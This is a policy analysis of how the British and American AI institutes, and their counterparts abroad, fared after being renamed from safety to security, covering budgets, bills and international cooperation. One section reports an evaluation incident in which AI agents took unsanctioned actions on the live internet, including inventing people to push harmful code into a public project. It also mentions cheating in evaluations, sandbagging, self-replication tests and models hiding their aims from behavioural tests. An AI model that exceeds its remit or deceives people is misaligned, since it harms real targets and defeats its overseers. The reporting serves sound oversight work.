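The grants also suggest that work on catastrophic risk continued. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 grant recipients of the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The project had £27 million by then, about three times the value of the systemic safety scheme that AISI opened under its old name, though some of the money came from outside partners. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists "potential loss of control" among the risks the project covers.

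Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. He had joined only a few months earlier, so he was not well placed to compare it with what came before.

### Agents acting outside their instructions

Until 2026, most of the AI Security Institute's evidence on loss of control was about what models could do when testers prompted them. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests, which measure whether a model could copy itself to other machines, had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also sometimes underperform on purpose when testers told them to. The institute had no evidence of a model trying either spontaneously.

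AISI found spontaneous misbehaviour the following summer. On 21 July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more serious problem that it discovered a week later. The institute had tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task on its own, took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

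In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A project maintainer saw the problem and rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that, in several cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people paying attention.

AISI acknowledged that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions were unlike those the public encounters. It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led the agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents broke the rules even when the intended route was open. AISI had seen only a small number of events and could not say how likely they were in other conditions. According to Eastern Eye,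 a British newspaper, AISI suspended further tests of Mythos and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a test for the behaviour it had found by accident. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

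These findings let AISI say publicly, in its incident report, that harm might come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from people who misuse public models. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". His list left out the risk from such agents, which the British tests came close to demonstrating.

### What developers did with the results

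The clearest evidence is about misuse. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weak points. He told the New York Times that when his team reports a flaw, the companies try to fix it and report back. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Indian Express. Davies gave no example of a company delaying a release because of an AISI result.

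There are signs that model safeguards are improving. BABL AI noted that AISI had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets past a model's refusals on many subjects, in every frontier model it tested. However, some newer safeguards took far more time and expertise to defeat. AISI's findings may have contributed to this, but developers also have their own security teams and hire other testers.

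The work on agents has had a less clear effect. AISI said it was continuing to investigate the July incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in October it published its view of which technical practices developers most urgently needed. Developers can patch a filter that a red team has beaten, but it is less obvious how to fix a model that deceives people because deception helped it finish its task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people and had previously seen no clear need to give such instructions to models with alignment training.

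### Hostile users and unsafe systems

Even if all of these figures are right, critics of the security label worry that officials trained to deal with adversaries will focus on what an attacker could do with an AI system and overlook what the system might do unprompted. Misuse is also usually easier to test for than loss of control. Supporters of the narrower remit see this as an advantage, but it could draw effort away from loss of control.

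The July incident gives this objection some support. AISI had designed the test to show what a capable human attacker could achieve, so it allowed internet access and removed the filters. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff found out on 28 July because general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system. Anyone thinking first about loss of control would have treated the agent as a possible adversary from the start, as AISI's own Control team did in its research. AISI has since concluded that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

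But a test for misuse uncovered the problem, so the two kinds of work are less separate than the objection implies. AISI was also thinking about hostile users before it was renamed. In the May 2024 progress report, Hogarth described agents as a big topic at AISI and stressed that they might help "a malicious actor".

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) take the objection further in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper published in May by two researchers at the company Lexsi Labs. They describe the British renaming and the American replacement as part of a "verification retreat", along with the change in the names of the international summits from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. They say each change had its own cause, but together they led away from checking for catastrophic risk before release "as the dominant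 public frame".

Their technical argument concerns behavioural testing, in which a tester gives a model tasks and observes the output. Such a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot rule out a hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during the test produces the same output as a model without one.

Seth and Sankarapu say a law or policy has an "audit gap" when the evidence it accepts assumes more access to the model than independent testers can actually obtain. They rate access on a five-level scale that begins with watching outputs and rises through documents to the model's inner workings. They compared assumed and obtainable access for 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks. In each of their seven main cases, testers lacked the access needed to check at least one kind of claim.

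This is a weak reading of the renamings. Seth and Sankarapu's evidence for the institutional retreat consists of names, remits and summit slogans, and they acknowledge that outside testing grew over the same period, including at AISI. AISI did more on loss of control after the change than before it. The phrase "dominant public frame" also limits the claim to how governments talk. A change in how they talk could still hurt safety advocates, who need ministers to keep treating catastrophic risk as a reason to act, but losing research would be worse.

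Their point about testing is much stronger, and it would apply to AISI under any name. The Indian Express noted that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models. In July, AISI reviewed the records of every run and still could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, which is the kind of question that behaviour alone does not settle.

AISI has begun to study models' internal computations, and in July 2025 it published a post on "white box" control, which uses those computations to detect trouble. Seth and Sankarapu want developers to extend their voluntary arrangements with testers to cover such evidence, including comparisons of a model before and after safety training. A security institute's vetted staff and secure buildings might help it obtain this evidence, which would be an advantage of the new role, although the July incident will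 not have helped AISI's case.

### The remit, the models and the incidents

Much of the growth in loss-of-control research came from models becoming more capable. Testers had little reason to study how agents deceive people when agents could barely finish a task. Models failed almost all of AISI's self-replication tests in 2023 but passed most of them by 2025. An institute with the original name and the original four areas of testing would have seen the same results. Hogarth had already said in May 2024 that agents might be the next stage.

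The incidents of 2026 are the most likely reason for the new money. Ministers announced the additional £120 million on 24 October, three months after AISI's own incident. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which had put governments under pressure to act. The technology trade body techUK also welcomed the money in *Budget Bytes* (2026) as something it had asked for.

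The narrower remit may have made it easier to present the award as security spending. techUK put the Budget's whole AI package at more than £700 million, of which more than £415 million went to security, a category that easily includes a body called the AI Security Institute. If the award is spread over three years, it would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%. The same package included £23 million for an AI Economics Institute and £30 million for local partnerships, so ministers were also willing to fund AI work without a security label, though in smaller amounts.

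The evidence suggests that the narrower remit explains little of AISI's growth up to 2025 and perhaps some of the increase in 2026. The security label may also have made the institute harder to cut. AISI kept its work on alignment and control through the arrival of a new prime minister and the abolition of its parent department in 2026. But it had also survived the change of governing party in July 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute.

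## Did dropping bias and ethics win support across parties?

The American institute, unlike the British one, came close to losing most of its staff. Prominent Republicans associated "safety" with censorship and diversity policy, and supporters of the reframing say the institute survived because it dropped the word and the subjects that went with it. But the institute escaped the worst cuts under its old name, and its main critic in the Senate also rejected the idea that AI was dangerous. By December 2026, agreement between the parties had produced a unanimous committee vote but very little money.

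### What Republicans objected to

The dispute began before Trump returned to office. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel Biden's order on AI and ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens", according to The Washington Times (2024). In July 2024, the Republican Party included the repeal in its platform and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

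Several Republicans in Congress nevertheless wanted to keep the institute. On 31 July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the institute into law, so a new president could not end it by cancelling an order. Three of the bill's seven sponsors were Republicans: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. MeriTalk reported that the bill passed on a voice vote, and Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it. The institute still had "safety" in its name at the time.

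Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, opposed the bill. He called the body "a radical AI Safety Institute" and mocked NIST for listing misinformation, environmental damage and the amplification of historical biases among the risks of AI. His amendment to rescind Biden's order failed 14 to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). But the committee accepted another of his amendments, which would have required the president to bar federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should check whether their systems affect some groups worse than others.

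With that amendment, the bill would have kept the institute while barring the government from much of the ethics work that Republicans disliked. Cruz killed it that year anyway, arguing that it would let the Biden administration over-regulate AI, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). This is only a rough test of the claim that bias was the obstacle, since a senator in opposition has other reasons to deny a president a new law in an election year.

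Cruz's opening statement, which the committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, suggests that he objected to more than work on bias and ethics. He spoke of a new bureaucracy that would protect people from disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race", and treated all four dangers as exaggerated. Dropping bias would have removed only one of them. In his view, big AI companies talked up existential dangers, which he called "theoretical", to obtain regulation that would shield them from competitors. In February 2025, his spokesman said that Cruz and the committee's Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'". For AI safety advocates, this is a more serious objection than hostility to diversity policy, because it rejects a view they hold.

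Cruz did directly attack the policing of speech and diversity principles in a later inquiry, but that inquiry targeted a nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*).

Some other Republicans seem to have minded the name more than the work. Jay Obernolte, a California congressman with a graduate degree in AI, backed a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Young said in 2024 that he would change the name or edit his own bill "to accommodate the needs or concerns of anyone". The best evidence for the claim is that these two Republicans, who wanted the institute to continue, were willing to give up its name before Trump took office.

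### The threat of February 2025

On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. NIST had about 3,400 employees, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was firing staff on probation across the government. Probation usually lasts for an employee's first year, and most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure earlier that month.

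The administration had not invited the institute's staff to the international AI summit in Paris the week before. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

Vance's remark and the missing invitation are good evidence of hostility to safety as a theme, but the planned dismissals are much weaker evidence. Axios wrote that it was not yet clear whether DOGE was targeting the institute for its work or because new employees were the easiest to fire. The same plan would have removed 57% of the NIST staff who worked on incentives for American chip factories and 67% of those who worked on chip research, and neither group had anything to do with speech or bias.

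The institute's defenders immediately appealed to national security. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the cuts "a gift to China". So at least some safety advocates had adopted the language of security and rivalry almost four months before Lutnick wrote it into the institute's remit.

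Congress divided along similar lines to the year before. Axios' sources said that three Republican senators, Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, were pushing back against gutting the agency. Their opposition may have been muted. The consultancy FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) noted that Young stressed NIST's importance without directly criticising the cuts, while Cruz said he was not worried. John Hickenlooper, a Democratic sponsor of the 2024 bill, warned that weakening NIST would "cede ground to China".

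By the end of February, Axios' sources thought that technical staff, a group that included everyone at the institute, might be spared. They said the institute was still examining frontier models for national security risks and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. In May, Axios wrote that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts.

The institute's security work probably helped it survive, as did senators and companies that found it useful. All of that was in place before the reframing, so the security work may well explain the institute's survival better than its later silence about discrimination does.

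### The draft name and ARI's reading

Axios reported in May on a draft announcement that would have called the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and kept its international work. Officials in a Republican administration were therefore still considering the word "safety" three months after the threatened cuts, which suggests the word was not unacceptable to Republicans.

A few days later Lutnick's announcement omitted it and complained of censorship. Someone senior may have objected, or the draft may never have had much standing. Axios relied on two people for the name, and only one had seen the text. Either way, officials seem to have decided to keep the institute before settling on its name.

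ARI welcomed the result. In its press release, which MacKenzie wrote up in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from lawmakers in both parties, industry groups and the public. He also welcomed the center's focus on security vulnerabilities and on risks from domestic and foreign models. MacKenzie pointed out that NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI began under the first Trump administration, which gave Republicans some reason to regard it as their own.

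An advocacy group that needs access to officials has a reason to interpret such announcements generously, and Carson was comparing the new center with the closure he had feared in February. But later reporting supports his main point. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden. Carson described support that already existed and did not say that dropping bias had won anyone over. He ended by telling lawmakers to make sure that the center had "sufficient resources and authority".

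### Money and law

Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation allows an agency to exist and sets how much money lawmakers may later give it. An appropriation then provides the money. The center has had small appropriations but, as of late November 2026, no authorisation.

| Sum for the center | Source of the money | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10m for 2026 | Annual appropriation | In law |
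| $10m over two years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating agencies' technology | Granted |
| $20m a year, 2027–2032 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved in committee, June |
| $100m a year | Draft Great American AI Act | No floor vote |

Transformer counted half of the loan towards 2026 and estimated the center's funding that year at about $15 million. By that estimate, AISI had almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

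The AI Security and Innovation Act is the clearest case of support across parties. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved it unanimously, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte was the sponsor. His bill would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The words "safety", "bias" and "fairness" do not appear in the text that the committee took up, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Its main provisions are these:

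- The center would measure risks from AI, including risks to national and economic security, and try to reduce misuse.
- Developers could agree to tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The agreements would be voluntary.
- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. No government could use information that a company had supplied to regulate the activity it concerned.
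- The center would have no power to make or enforce rules.
- The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send advice straight to the National Security Council.
- The center could cooperate with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that the law treats as adversaries.
- The law would expire after five years.

Safety advocates would gain something from this. A later commerce secretary could not abolish the center simply by announcing it, and the right to cooperate abroad would suit them better than Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation. The center would also help develop voluntary standards for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Loss of control is not mentioned, but a willing director could include it under the general duty to measure risks.

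The unanimous vote committed lawmakers to little, however, because the bill places no obligation on any company and would add about $5 million a year to the center's 2026 budget. The Senate's 2024 bill also relied on voluntary standards and tests. The main changes since then are that security has replaced safety, Republicans now run the administration in charge of the center, and AI systems have become much more capable. Any of these could explain why Republicans found it easier to vote yes.

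Funding was harder to settle. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it, but Transformer's sources said a procedural rule had stopped such amendments before anyone could formally introduce them. The rule prevents a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Obernolte withdrew a separate proposal to lift the limit of 15 on the specialists the center could hire outside normal federal pay rules.

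The larger sum comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte released in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors of frontier models. The draft would also have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models for three years. According to Transformer, this provision was too broad for most Democrats and nearly ended the draft's chances. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that federal rules would override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, among others.

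By this point the two parties had moved from arguing about bias to arguing about whether Washington could override the states, and no change to the center's name or remit would have settled that dispute.

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass a package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The article put the sum for the center at $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Three years after Biden's administration founded the institute, Congress had still not written it into law.

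Other bills with sponsors from both parties also use the language of security, but they do not all help the center. In October a Republican and a Democrat introduced a bill under which NIST would write voluntary standards to protect AI models from foreign theft (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). In November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to submit powerful models for review before release. Developers could generally release the models only after acting on the reviewers' recommendations. The reviewers would come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

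Safety advocates have wanted mandatory testing before release since 2023, so this bill would be a large gain for many of them. But it would leave the center with little to do in the most important tests. Once lawmakers see AI testing as national security work, they may prefer to give it to an agency with more money, more staff with security clearances and a longer history of secrecy.

### What voters wanted

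Polls suggest that voters in both parties supported AI safety measures without the security wording. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (December 2024) cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. In the survey, 80% of voters, including 76% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats, preferred compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models and government oversight of their release. The question used the word "safety" and described a policy far stronger than a voluntary testing institute.

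Later polls found similar results. Tom's Hardware cited a 2026 poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety was more important than having frontier models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reported that 56% of voters in an exit poll at the November 2026 elections called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

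The exit poll combined AI with data centers, and someone angry about electricity prices may not care about loss of control. None of the three polls compared "safety" with "security", and people readily agree that safety matters when a pollster asks. Support in polls also does little to protect an institute. In November 2024, a large majority of Republicans apparently wanted compulsory safety measures, even though their party had just won an election on a promise to cancel Biden's order. Probably few voters knew the institute existed.

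If the new wording helped, it did so with a much smaller group: the people in the White House, the Commerce Department and Congress who could close the institute or cut its funding. Even among them, the word "safety" soon came back into use. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It began with more than two dozen members, and its three chairs include a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

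### Britain

The American explanation does not fit the British case. A Labour government told AISI not to work on bias, even though Labour supporters might be expected to care more about discrimination. Kyle also had no obvious need to win over the Conservatives, who had founded the institute.

The timing suggests that Kyle may also have had the Trump administration in mind. He announced the change days after the Paris summit, where both Britain and the United States had declined to sign the final declaration. A British minister who wanted to stay close to the administration had reason to drop the word "safety", which its vice-president had just ridiculed. But neither the press release nor Kyle's statement to Parliament gave this reason.

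Support for stricter rules also crosses party lines in Britain, and the campaign for them has not relied on the new name. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign group ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build such models, but its minister in the Lords offered none in October 2025.

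British advocates therefore have supporters in several parties and an institute that both main parties have funded. They still lack the law they want, and the renaming has not visibly made it more likely. If anything, a well-regarded institute with voluntary access may make it easier for ministers to say they are already dealing with the problem.

### The new Congress

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump remains president, so the center now answers to a Republican administration and depends on a Democratic Congress for money.

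Some of the likely consequences are good for safety advocates. In September, 107 House Democrats had already asked the Republican speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Maria Cantwell, who led the 2024 bill to put the institute into law, has proposed that developers report serious incidents, including loss of control over AI agents. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the Great American AI Act that deals with catastrophic risk, and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones.

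Crowell & Moring expected the new majorities to press for civil rights legislation too. Concerns about fairness and discrimination could therefore return to federal AI policy, and perhaps to the center's own work.

But Democrats disagree about who should do the testing. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants a process led by NIST. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu of California would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until it was fully staffed, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Most of these plans could go ahead without the center. Some Democrats may not want to give new powers to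 a body that has spent more than a year adapting to Trump's priorities, especially after the administration removed its director and stopped it from publishing assessments in 2026.

Democrats cannot easily change it either, because they are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. They can summon officials to hearings and will have the larger say over the center's funding. The commerce secretary will keep control of its remit unless Trump signs a law that changes it.

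If Obernolte's package passes before January, the new majority will inherit a center with a stronger legal basis and a remit focused mainly on security. Under the terms the Science Committee approved, these would last into the next president's term. If the package fails, Democrats can write their own version, but the center will remain as vulnerable to a hostile administration as it was in February 2025.

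## How did institutes that kept the word "safety" fare?

The governments of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore all kept the name "AI Safety Institute" through 2025 and 2026. In that time, three of them promised their institutes more money and also gave them security work. All four countries belong to the Network, the international group of government AI institutes, as does the European Union through its AI Office. These four countries are the nearest thing to a comparison group for Britain and the United States.

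Most of the staff figures below are rough ones from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The figure for AISI is about twice the number of employees The Indian Express reported two months later, so the two figures probably include different people.

| Body | Name in 2025–26 | Work on bias, synthetic content or societal effects | Money and staff | Access to models before release |
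|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 | Human influence and societal resilience, but not bias | About £66m a year; about 200 staff | Voluntary; Anthropic withheld a model in September 2026 |
| CAISSI, United States | Lost "Safety" in June 2025; new name again in autumn 2026 | Not in its six clauses | $10m a year; about 60 staff | Voluntary |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | All three | ¥8.8bn in extra funds; about 30 staff | No model testing of its own by April 2026 |
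| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | Unchanged | — | "Sharply increased" funding for 2026 | — |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | All three | C$50m over five years; another C$50m promised in June 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Unchanged | Tests across languages | — | — |
| EU AI Office | Unchanged; never included "safety" | Part of the Commission, whose AI Act protects fundamental rights | About 60 staff | Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

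### Japan

Japan founded its institute in February 2024. The institute defines "safety" broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, including the defence ministry and the police, according to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its remit therefore combines the subject Kyle excluded with the kind of partners he brought in. The institute is not a regulator and cannot issue fines or approvals, as JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains.

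Japan's institute has also done little testing. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office admitted in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself. The institute had paid NEC and other companies to develop a tool that checks models for harmful output, then published it under its own name. It did not look for backdoors or for models designed to steer people's opinions. The officials blamed a shortage of staff and money, which had left the institute writing guides for companies. The institute also pointed to limits on civil service pay and the difficulty of working across many organisations with different rules on information.

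On 19 December 2025, ten days after the British government announced that the Network had dropped "safety" from its name, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to build the Japanese institute up to 200 people, to match Britain's. The Japanese institute's supplementary budget rose from ¥380 million for the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion for 2025. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, the second sum is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's annual budget, though some of it pays for research on the safety of robots. The plan aims for 60 staff within a year and 100 within three, half of what Takaichi asked for.

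Japan's institute got this increase without dropping the word "safety", but security arguments helped. Takaichi cited public anxiety about the safety of AI and told ministers to take every precaution on AI security. Her Liberal Democratic Party wanted the institute to prepare for cyber attacks by AI systems and to test frontier models before release.

The plan would widen the institute's work. Its roadmap lists tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons, along with tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement. The institute would also help the government investigate discriminatory treatment in education and hiring. None of the planned tests covers loss of control. Some of the people the Cabinet Office consulted wanted the institute to set priorities because of its limited resources, which is close to the British argument for a narrower remit. With 30 people,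 the institute is at least a fair example of a remit too wide for its resources, although the officials blamed its budget.

The institute still has limited access to frontier models. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information about evaluations, develop tests and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's list of the memorandum's main points does not include access to models before release.

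### Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the EU

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. The institute sits in the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada and pays for research through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the National Research Council. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists projects on deepfakes, misinformation, AI-made material in the justice system, and bias against dialects spoken by linguistic minorities. Other projects concern the risks of autonomous agents.

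In July 2025 the institute also gave C$1 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which supports research on loss of control (Government of Canada, 2025).

Ottawa has since moved its institute closer to security work. In its national AI strategy of June 2026, the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute for technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks, according to Mondaq's *Canada's AI For All Strategy*. It planned to deal with algorithmic bias through new legislation. In October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership, and their institutes committed to further cooperation. The two governments will pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 3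 December Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave the institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence, days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

Early access is also the weak point of Canada's institute. When it launched, an official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the government had not decided whether to seek to assess systems before release. The institute later agreed to work on research and testing with Cohere, the main Canadian developer of language models.

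South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. When the safety institute launched, its director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was "not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Kim specializes in AI ethics and reliability, but the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists "response to AI risks in national security" among his staff's tasks.

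In October 2025 Kim said that the leading institutes were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats posed by the models themselves to malicious use, according to Yoo's report for the regulatory news service MLex, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025). He planned to spend his larger 2026 budget on more testing capacity. If Kim was right, keeping the old name gives safety advocates little protection. AISI changed "safety" to "security" in its name and expanded its work on loss of control, while an institute that keeps "safety" can still lose interest in the subject.

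Singapore has published less that is relevant to this question. Its institute led tests of models in several languages with Britain. In July 2026 it published an essay on how to test a complete AI product as people use it, rather than only the model inside. That work is useful to a government that buys AI products from abroad, but it has little directly to do with catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Office differs from the others because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers over AI developers began on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the think tank BISI on Bengio's second report. Legislation gave the Commission the binding powers that safety advocates want, and the office's name played no part.

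### How the Network dropped the word

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the Network promised to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to "suggest solutions" that would minimise harm (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its four priorities were research on risks and capabilities, common methods of testing, shared guidance on how to interpret the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

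The Network's members met in Vancouver in July 2025, for the first time since Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes. Someone proposed renaming the Network too, but some members objected and the proposal failed, Kim told MLex (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Kim did not publicly identify the members on either side. He said the group had agreed to keep working together on safety despite the differences between governments.

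At the San Diego meeting in December, the members accepted the change, and the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, Kim confirmed that this followed calls led by Britain to abandon the old label, and said it was mainly meant to realign the group's priorities with rapid changes in AI. British officials gave much the same reason in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, but did not explain why those changes required removing "safety" from the name.

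The new mandate is narrower. Members now aim to agree on sound ways to measure what advanced AI systems can do. They no longer promise to suggest solutions or list inclusion as a separate priority, though they still agree that testers should consider different languages and cultures. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarised the San Diego discussions. Reducing harm was the group's purpose in 2024, but one open question was whether evaluators should use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to harm.

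The loss looks smaller for practical work. Testing and shared guidance were two of the original four priorities, and members have continued both. By their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, they had finished their first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and record the results. They planned to focus particularly on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Better methods would help anyone who wants to test for loss of control, but the guidance does not oblige any member to do so.

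By July 2025, when the members rejected the first proposal for a new name, they already expected Britain to take over the leadership from the United States after November, so its new role was not simply a reward for renaming. The British government called the position "Network Coordinator" and did not say why the other members chose Britain. One likely reason is that AISI was the best-staffed institute and already led or shared in much of the joint work, as Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) noted. Another is that Lutnick had told the American center to resist foreign regulation, which made it an awkward choice to lead a cooperative body.

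The United States stayed in, however, and hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, although Lutnick did not create CAISI until seven months later. NIST also said that many of the points members agreed on reflected CAISI's work. Keeping the United States involved may be the best argument for the Network's new name, since most leading models are American. But the United States had stayed for ten months of the Trump administration under the old name, and there is no public evidence that it threatened to leave over the name.

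### What the comparison can show

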